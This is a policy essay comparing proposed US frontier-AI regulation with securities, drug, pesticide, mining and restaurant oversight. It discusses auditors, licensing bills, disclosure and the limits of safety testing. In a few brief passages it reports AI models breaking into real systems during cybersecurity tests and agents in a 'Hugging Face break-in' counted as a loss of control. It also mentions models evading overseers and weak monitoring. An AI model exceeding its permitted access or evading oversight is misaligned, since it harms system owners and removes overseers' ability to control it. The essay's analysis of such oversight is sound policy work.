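Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without being on it. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and they must sign and date a statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the register. It has no duty to inspect a sample of audits every year, which is most of what the PCAOB does. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, before California has to open its register.

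Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organizations is feasible. If the commission favors one, it must also consider a licensing scheme. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that it expects Virginia's legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027.

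### The Cato Institute's objections

An article from the Cato Institute accepts that frontier AI carries real risks and that existing agencies are poorly equipped to judge them, but argues that self-regulation under federal supervision tends to turn into federal regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short often enough that Congress gave the SEC much wider powers in 1975, and the agency now approves or reviews most of what self-regulatory bodies do.

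The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private group coercive power unless a government agency keeps final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would hold at least as much power over a company. Courts would probably require reviews and appeals, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

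The Cato Institute article proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each testing for one kind of risk under an agency that already knows the field. A body testing for cyberattack risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, for example, and one testing for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard. The government could block a release or punish a company, but a private body could do so only after an agency had promptly reviewed its decision.

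This would work better for biology than for loss of control, because no existing department has much experience of models that evade their overseers. The objection about delay applies more to penalties than to standards. Thomas's plan already gives the agency the final decision, and a new benchmark could still take effect the day the body published it. A company whose model the body had suspended would have a long wait, but that seems reasonable when the decision might cost it billions.

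### Capture by a few large firms

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and Thomas thinks an AI body would have about a dozen. If its members split the budget equally, each would pay more than 8% of it, compared with 0.03% for each of 3,000 brokers. Punishing members would also be harder. When FINRA expels a broker, its customers move to another one, but everyone involved would know that suspending a leading AI model would disrupt thousands of businesses that run on it.

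Even an industry with thousands of members can sway its regulator. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor ran Nasdaq and had done little about this. The SEC made the regulator reform its board and reserve seats for the public.

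Capture could also hurt competitors. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. He would accept self-regulation only as one part of AI policy.

Thomas replies that AI companies already lobby in private, and that a self-regulatory organization would move some of that influence into a public process with a government veto. He argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, among which a fraudster like Bernard Madoff could hide for years. He also thinks compliance costs wouldn't keep newcomers out, since anyone training a frontier model is already spending billions.

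That last reply addresses the cost of the rules but not their content. Hassabis, for example, wants the tests to encourage models that reason in text people can read. There are good safety reasons for this, but such tests would favor companies whose models already work that way and penalize a rival with a different design. The point about numbers is stronger, provided the supervising agency has enough experts of its own to understand what it is overseeing.

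*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and researchers for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to banks paying for credit ratings on their own mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but they could not fund decisions about what counts as safe. It also raises concerns about access, because outside testers now see a model only if its developer agrees, and they need that agreement for each release.

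Separate funding would help, but companies can also put pressure on a standards body through legislators. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have cut reported profits. Technology companies campaigned against the rule, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it. FASB backed down and let companies disclose the cost in a footnote. It finally required companies to count the options as an expense in 2004, after Enron collapsed.

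## The case for government approval instead of disclosure

FASB backed down over stock options after technology companies complained to the Senate. Some reformers conclude from this that the government should set AI safety standards itself. Many of them also reject the securities model altogether, because disclosure regulation lets a company sell a dangerous product once it has described the danger. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity in its system card and put it on sale. A rule that requires only honest disclosure would allow this, while an approval rule would have required someone outside OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

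In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made this case to Senate leaders. They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards, and that the government must set those standards because technology companies can't be trusted to. They also asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them to customers or their own staff.

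### Blue sky laws and the choice of 1933

American securities regulation began by requiring government approval. In 1911 Kansas passed a law requiring companies to apply to the state's bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, before selling shares there. Dolley could refuse if he found the company's plan unfair or thought it didn't promise investors a fair return. He reported that he had approved fewer than 100 of about 1,500 applications in the first year and a half. People called such statutes "blue sky" laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. By 1933 every state except Nevada had one, though some punished only fraud.

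The laws didn't prevent the losses that followed the 1929 crash. Promoters sold by mail from other states, where an official in Kansas couldn't act against them, and many states exempted shares that traded on a big exchange. An early draft of the federal Securities Act would have extended merit regulation to the whole country by letting the Federal Trade Commission cancel an offering if it judged the business unsound. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Congress for a narrower law, under which the federal government would not appear to approve or guarantee any security and the seller would be responsible for telling the whole truth. Congress dropped the draft and passed a disclosure law based largely on English company law.

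States kept their own powers. Officials in the stricter ones refused offerings in which the founders had paid far less for their shares than the public would, or in which insiders had extra votes. They also made some famous mistakes, such as in 1980, when Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's first offering because regulators thought the price was too high. In 1996 Congress ended state merit review for shares listed on the major national exchanges.

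Apple's case is a good argument against letting officials judge prices, but it has less to do with safety, because blue sky laws protected investors, as prospectuses do. A merit regulator reviewing Alder, the invented pesticide company, would have asked whether $10 was a fair price for a share, but would have had little reason to ask about the wells.

### What the makers of drugs and pesticides must prove

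Federal drug law moved from requiring honest labels to requiring approval. The 1906 law prohibited false labels but didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they didn't.

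Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically, much as a registration statement for shares does after 20 days. Congress changed the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Since then, a company has had to prove that a new drug works and is safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it.

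A company needs the FDA's permission even to test a new drug on people. Testing usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and expands to trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, which compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA staff then examine the results, often including data on individual patients, and aim to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it. If they approve the drug, they also approve its label. The system therefore still includes disclosure, but only after the FDA has judged the drug acceptable.

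Pesticide law is an even closer match for AI, because pesticides can harm people who never bought them. A maker must register each product with the Environmental Protection Agency and supply data showing that it won't do unreasonable harm to people or the environment. Alder could sell its shares if it disclosed the contaminated wells, but it would have to satisfy the agency about the water contamination before it could sell the pesticide.

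### Three bills in Congress

The idea of government approval for AI models dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI openly called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS. The politics then turned against regulation, and the states settled on published safety frameworks. Interest in stronger rules returned in 2026. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws.

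*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
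| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, which must approve each advanced model before release | Commerce Secretary |
| What the government can block | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model it hasn't approved | Any release that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency halts |
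| Binding federal safety standards | No | A model needs approval | Yes, and the government writes them |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to securities law. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it was harmful on balance because it overrode state laws so broadly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also objected to the override, according to ArcaMax. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act, said that version would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill to allow stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally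 joined the revised version.

The July version would have required a transparency report at or before each release, as California does, and directed the Commerce Department to license the verification organizations. Its penalties were far heavier than those in the states. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a company could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

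*The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the definition.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as full licensing. The practical difference from the FRONTIER Act is that if officials are unsure or haven't finished, the model stays unreleased, as a drug would, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials would have to act to stop it. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

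The SAFE AI Act would go further than either bill by having government evaluators test models before a company used them internally. A law that controlled only releases would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Securities law gives the SEC no similar power over how quickly a company expands.

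Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Drug makers carry roughly the same burden.

The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. AI models improve quickly enough for that delay to matter. Eighteen months before these bills appeared, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.

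### Approval without a licensing law

The federal government already decides when some frontier models can go on sale, although Congress has never set up a licensing system. The Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. Bullock dates its change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

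On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this clearance as de facto government approval.

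*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. A developer may refuse a voluntary review, but it now knows that the government can take its best product off the market, so an underwriter would advise it to cooperate.

This arrangement has the force of licensing without most of the rules that usually come with it. In June, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department what standards and evidence it had used, according to the office of Rep. Liccardo. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Unlike an AI developer, a company applying to sell shares can read the SEC's rules and the comments other companies received, and guess fairly well what its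 own reviewers will want.

A statute could also weaken approval. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

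### The cost of waiting

Approval takes time, and the delay harms people who would have benefited from the product. In the early 1970s researchers found that patients in Britain could get many useful drugs that the FDA had not yet approved. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one in the decade after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Even a year would be too slow for AI, where a new model may replace the old one within months. Delay can also harm safety, for example if it keeps a model that finds software flaws away from the people who repair them.

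Nobody is proposing a year, however. The June order allows for 30 days, and the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer took weeks. The more serious constraint is staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, points out that a test before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. An overworked office will either hold models back for no good reason or approve them without proper scrutiny.

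The number of reviews may be manageable, since the institute counts only about five frontier labs. If each released a major model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have two or three reviews under way at a time. The institute suggests that at this scale government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing, which would need a new profession. This is a reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act's evaluators to the outside organizations in the other two bills, at least until those organizations have some experience.

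### Political discretion

An official who can block a product can use that power to reward friends or punish critics. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1991 that small banks had lobbied for the early blue sky laws because shares competed with bank deposits for people's savings. If so, the Kansas commissioner, who supervised banks, was protecting them as well as investors. The stakes would be much higher in AI, where holding back one company's model for a month could drive its customers to a rival.

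Supporters of licensing can answer that the government already has this discretion and is using it with few visible limits. A law could make officials publish the standard, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend them in court. This argument is strong against people who prefer the present arrangement but weaker against those who would abolish the power to block models, because a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" leaves plenty of room for favoritism whatever procedures the law requires.

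### Evidence for a refusal

The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but a regulator reviewing an AI model has no equally good test of whether the model will cause a catastrophe. People may use it in ways nobody tried beforehand, and a rare disaster won't show up in a few weeks of testing. The regulator could easily refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Its approval might reassure people who ought to be worried, so Roosevelt's concern about government guarantees applies here too.

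A regulator can refuse a product on weak evidence of harm if the law makes the seller prove safety. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the thalidomide application in 1960, had no proof that the drug caused birth defects, but she kept it off the US market because the company hadn't supplied enough evidence that it was safe. She went on asking for more until the company gave up. However, no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never help to cause a disaster, so a regulator who demanded such proof would refuse every model.

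Officials can also approve a release with conditions. They can limit a model to a small group of users, as they did with GPT-5.6, or require stronger safeguards, like those Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4. These conditions make mistakes less harmful. They work best while the developer still controls access, because nobody can recall the copies once it has published the model's weights.

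## Whether the people at risk can act on what is disclosed

A regulator who holds back a dangerous model decides on behalf of people who were not consulted. Supporters of government approval think this is necessary because those people can't protect themselves, however much a developer publishes. Supporters of disclosure reply that investors, customers and other readers will react to the information and push developers toward safety. Looking at how disclosure protects an investor, and how much of that would work for a stranger to the developer, can help us judge between these views.

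### How an investor uses a prospectus

Suppose investors learn from Alder's prospectus that its pesticide has reached some wells, and they estimate a 10% chance of lawsuits that would halve the company's value. An investor who had thought the shares worth $10 can decline to buy them or offer less. Her expected loss is 5%, so $9.50 would be a fair price. She can also spread her savings equally over Alder and 99 other companies, so that she would lose only 1% of her savings if Alder's shares became worthless. If she already owns the shares when the news comes out, she can sell, though the price will probably have fallen by then.

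A small investor can benefit from a prospectus without reading it. Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006), in *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation*, argue that the law works mainly through "information traders", the analysts and professional investors who study companies. Disclosure rules save them the cost of finding facts, and fraud rules save them some of the cost of checking those facts. Insider-trading rules stop executives from profiting from the same facts first. If the professionals read about a company's wells in its prospectus and won't pay more than about $9.50 a share, the price settles near there, and a dentist who has never heard of the wells pays about $9.50 too. On this account, any help for small investors is mostly indirect, and Goshen and Parchomovsky write that securities regulation "is not a consumer protection law".

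Scholars disagree about how much the dentist gains. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Marginal Benefits of the Core Securities Laws* (2020) argues that the rules on disclosure, fraud and insider trading add very little protection for diversified investors. Someone who owns a whole-market fund overpays for some shares and underpays for others, so many of the errors cancel out.

Still, investors as a group do seem to value disclosure. Before 1964, American companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt from most of the reporting rules that had applied to listed companies since 1934. Congress extended those rules to the larger ones in the 1964 amendments that created section 12(g). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen studied these companies' share prices in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006). The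 companies most affected by the law gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, they outperformed similar listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%.

Some of that gain may have come at the expense of insiders who could no longer take advantage of other shareholders. Even so, the result is a good reason to make a large private AI developer register with the SEC to protect its own investors. We can't infer from it whether anyone outside the companies became safer, because share prices don't measure that.

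### A bystander with the same information

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in a small hospital's computers, lock its records and demand a ransom, and the hospital postpones a patient's surgery for three weeks. Neither the patient nor the hospital has ever used the model. Two months earlier, the model's developer had published an accurate account of the model's hacking abilities, and the patient had read all of it.

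The patient had no chance to decline, because nobody had offered her anything. Boycotting the developer's products wouldn't have helped, since the criminals were the customers. An investor who buys Alder at $9.50 gets 50 cents off for bearing the risk of a lawsuit, but the patient gets nothing for bearing the risk of an attack. Economists call harm like hers an externality, because it falls on someone outside the transaction.

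She can't diversify either, because she has only one body. Insurance partly substitutes for diversification, but only against financial losses. Her policy may cover the extra bills, and a court might one day award her damages, but neither would get her the surgery on time. She also can't escape the risk the way an investor can by selling. She could move to another town, but its hospital would face the same criminals.

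The patient's lack of such professionals may matter most, since the dentist relied on them entirely. Nobody trades in the patient's risk, so no analyst makes a living by studying it for her. Analysts will read the developer's report, but they will be estimating what an attack might cost the developer, which may be close to nothing if the courts are unlikely to hold the developer responsible.

The hospital can, however, make the harm less likely, which an investor usually can't. If its technicians know that a new model can find flaws in old software, they can update their machines, disconnect the ones they can't update and practice working on paper. This makes early warning about cyberattacks valuable even to people who never bought the model. Early warning is much less useful for a biological attack, because an ordinary person can do very little to prepare.

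### Readers who could act for the bystander

Regulators have the strongest powers, but a disclosure law doesn't necessarily let them use those powers against the danger disclosed. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer that accurately reports an alarming test result and follows its own framework has complied. An official who reads the report and wants to keep the model off the market needs authority from another source, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June 2026.

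A business customer can choose a different model or write safety conditions into the contract. A bank will look closely for signs that a model invents figures or leaks account details, because those failures would hurt it. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital, and may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

Insurers come closer to sharing the patient's interests. A company that insures a developer against lawsuits can charge more if the safeguards look weak, and one that insures the hospital can insist on software updates. Both need estimates of how often losses will happen and how large they will be. They have no such estimates for a catastrophe, and Anthropic doubted in its prospectus that the whole industry could cover one.

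A developer's own staff often know more than the published report contains. The report is useful to them mainly because it puts the company's claims in writing. An engineer who knows that her team skipped a test can recognize and report a false statement about that test, and SB 53 protects her if she does.

Investors can sell their shares or pay less for new ones, but only when they expect the danger to cost the company money. Researchers have looked for reactions to disclosure among investors, customers and neighbors in several older industries.

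### Restaurants

Diners can act on what is disclosed much more easily than the hospital patient because they can eat somewhere else. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county's inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with a hygiene grade. Some restaurants had to display the card in the window at once, and most of the county's cities made display compulsory during 1998.

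In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied the effects of hygiene grade cards on restaurants in Los Angeles, using inspection results and confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue hadn't responded to its hygiene, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

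Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the illness figure was cited in 61% of the debates they identified over whether to adopt grading. They had assumed the figure was right when designing a trial of grading in Seattle. When they expanded the hospital data from five years to about 26, they found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994.

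The original method produced nearly the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, where nobody had changed the grading rules. It also relied on the false assumption that foodborne illnesses and other digestive complaints followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, an apparent fall of about 24% became a rise of about 2%, effectively no change.

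In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that restaurants in neighboring counties might have cleaned up too. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a simpler explanation.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners react to a grade still stands. A later experiment with Yelp and the city of San Francisco supports this evidence. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. If AI models carried a simple safety grade where businesses choose between them, some businesses would probably switch.

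It is unclear whether AI grades would make the public safer. Researchers disagree about whether restaurant hygiene grades did so in Los Angeles, even though diners there could use them to protect themselves, whereas readers of an AI grade would mostly be protecting other people. Jin and Leslie also found a suspicious number of restaurants with exactly 90 points, the lowest score for an A, and thought inspectors were probably overlooking some violations. An AI evaluator might also be tempted to overlook problems when a client is one point away from a "high risk" rating.

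### Mines

The evidence from mining is more encouraging, and it involves investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a Form 8-K whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for a serious breach. The government was already publishing these records on a website, so the law made almost no new information public.

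This allowed Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) to isolate the effect of reporting the records directly to investors. Their paper, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners weren't. Chicago Booth, the business school where most of them worked, summarizes the results in *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Safety citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an order that appeared in an 8-K as after one that appeared only on the website. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Banks and brokers accounted for about half of the downloads of these filings, and news organizations for about a quarter.

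A fall of 1.4% would have taken about $21 billion off Anthropic's value at its offering price, far more than a fine under SB 53. The fall would probably be smaller at a company of that size, and mine investors have an immediate reason to care about an imminent danger order because it can stop work in part of a mine. But even a much smaller fall would be a larger threat than the fine.

Other researchers doubt that investors care this much. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction when coal companies made the required disclosures, and only mixed evidence of a reaction to deaths. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that such rules stretch the legal idea of materiality "to a breaking point". She also points out that the rules don't cover mines whose owners aren't registered with the SEC. A similar rule for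 AI wouldn't cover OpenAI until it went public.

The mining results suggest an inexpensive experiment for AI, in which a listed developer could disclose in its SEC filings any serious incident that a state had already made public. However, the mining records came from government inspectors who regularly visit every mine and count events that happen often. An AI developer mostly writes its own safety record, and that record can be clean until the company's first catastrophe.

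### Fracking wells

People who live near fracking wells resemble the families near Alder's factory more closely than diners or miners do, because they often have no dealings with the business that might hurt them. Fracking companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and some of the salty wastewater can end up in rivers. Several American states began requiring these companies to disclose information about their wells, without setting new limits on pollution.

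In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) used salts typical of fracking to track its impact on nearby surface water. After the disclosure rules came in, this impact fell by 9% to 17%. In a later summary of the study, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) put the reduction at 9% to 14% and reported no significant decline in fracking itself. Instead, companies worked more carefully, for example by spilling less wastewater. The water improved most where local news media and campaigners were active.

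This is the best evidence here that disclosure can protect people who buy nothing and own no shares. But residents near a well can tell that they are the ones at risk. They can find out which company runs it, meet each other and have somebody test the stream. The future victims of an AI-assisted attack can't identify themselves in advance and have nothing to test. Any pressure would have to come from the public at large, or from campaigners who care about the risk in general, and a developer can ignore that for longer than it could ignore angry voters in one county.

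### What to publish and what to keep confidential

People need published information to put public pressure on a developer. Publishing a prospectus for a share offering causes few problems, because it may help a competitor but nobody can use a company's accounts to injure people. A full report on a dangerous AI model, however, might help someone do real damage.

The risk of disclosure depends on the level of detail. The scores Anthropic published from its bioweapons planning test of Claude Opus 4 help readers judge the danger but are of little use to a terrorist. The participants' plans, or a list of prompts that got past the safeguards, would be far more useful to him. But a scientist would want to see those plans and prompts to judge whether the test was sound.

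| | Who can check the developer | What an attacker may learn | Cost in public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone with the expertise | Working methods, as well as which model to use | Little, unless developers stop running tests whose results they would have to publish |
| Publication with redactions | Anyone, but only from what remains | The conclusions and perhaps some clues | Readers can't tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one |
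| Confidential filing | The agency's staff | Nothing, unless the file leaks | The public can't judge the developer or the agency |

The company with the most to lose from the report chooses what to redact. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original, but that helps only if someone with authority asks to read it. The missing passages can change a reader's view. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

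Confidential filing prevents a developer from selecting what to disclose in its own interest, since the agency can see everything. But it gives up the effects found in the mining and fracking studies. Mine safety records were already public in 2010 and still did more good once they appeared where investors would notice them. A confidential summary filed with California's Office of Emergency Services can't affect a share price or bring residents to a public meeting.

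Banking shows the risk of relying on the agency alone. American bank examiners keep their findings secret, partly because publishing them could start a run on a bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had found many of the bank's problems, but depositors and journalists couldn't read the warnings. They therefore couldn't ask why the bank hadn't fixed the problems or why nobody had forced it to.

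Computer security researchers often delay publishing a software flaw so that it can be fixed first. They tell the software maker privately, commonly give it 90 days to issue a fix, and then publish the details. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and many users have already updated their machines by the time attackers read about the flaw. An AI developer could handle software flaws its model finds the same way, while immediately warning hospitals and other likely targets that the capability exists.

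Waiting 90 days to publish a method for making a pathogen would not make it less dangerous. The developer could still publish its conclusion and the overall test scores, but the method would have to stay confidential. Readers would then need some other reason to believe the conclusion.

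## Whether a model's safety can be audited as accounts can

An auditor's opinion could give people a reason to trust a developer's safety disclosures, as it does for investors who read a company's accounts. But accounts are unusually easy to check, and a new AI model lacks most of the features that make them so.

### What makes accounts auditable

Suppose Alder's accounts record a $200,000 sale of pesticide to a farm cooperative last October. Its auditor can check the order, the delivery note that the cooperative's driver signed and the payment on Alder's bank statement. She can also write to the cooperative and ask what it bought. Alder would have had to forge several documents and find a customer willing to lie to invent the sale.

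The sale is over, so the evidence exists and won't change, and outsiders hold some of it. Alder and the cooperative both recorded it in dollars, so the auditor can add it to thousands of other sales and compare the total with the cash that came in. Accounting standards determine which year it belongs to. She can also tolerate small errors. If Alder earns $40 million before tax, she might plan her work to catch errors that add up to $2 million and not worry about one of $3,000.

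Accounts contain some estimates about the future, such as how many customers won't pay, or what Alder will owe if the families near its factory sue. Auditors find these the hardest part of the job. They check whether the method is reasonable and how last year's estimates turned out. But most companies' accounts also contain many items, such as cash, sales and debts, that an auditor can verify directly.

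### The same checks on a new model

A model has no operating history on the day of its release. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran certain tests and got certain scores, but the public cares more about what the model will do over the following months, for millions of users, with tools that may not exist yet.

The developer holds nearly all the records, and even an honest developer can lose track of them. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company came across those tests in August, while assembling transcripts for evaluators at METR, and found a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million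 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Auditors call missing records a problem of completeness, and finding them is harder than checking the records they already have. An outsider's request did reveal the missing transcripts, which is a point in favor of auditing. But a financial auditor who suspects a missing sale can ask the customer, while METR has no equivalent third party to ask about a missing test.

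AI safety has no common unit like the dollar. Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report on eight main claims, in which it judged various dangers to be "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "low". There is no rule for how many "somewhat unlikely" dangers add up to a "low" one. The Illinois law refers to accepted auditing standards, but those cover how to gather evidence, not how safe a model must be. There is also no agreement on how large an error must be to matter. A 1% error rate may be acceptable in a translation tool, but not in a model if each error gives a would-be poisoner a working recipe.

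Tests are also much better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer once has shown that it can, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR couldn't find the limit without writing harder ones. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment drew partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, which an accountant would treat as management's word.

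### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests for one kind of dangerous failure, and the model passes them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

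At a failure rate of 0.3%, a billion uses would produce three million failures. The real number could be zero, but the tests don't rule out three million. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate, which shows how many tests a stronger claim would need.

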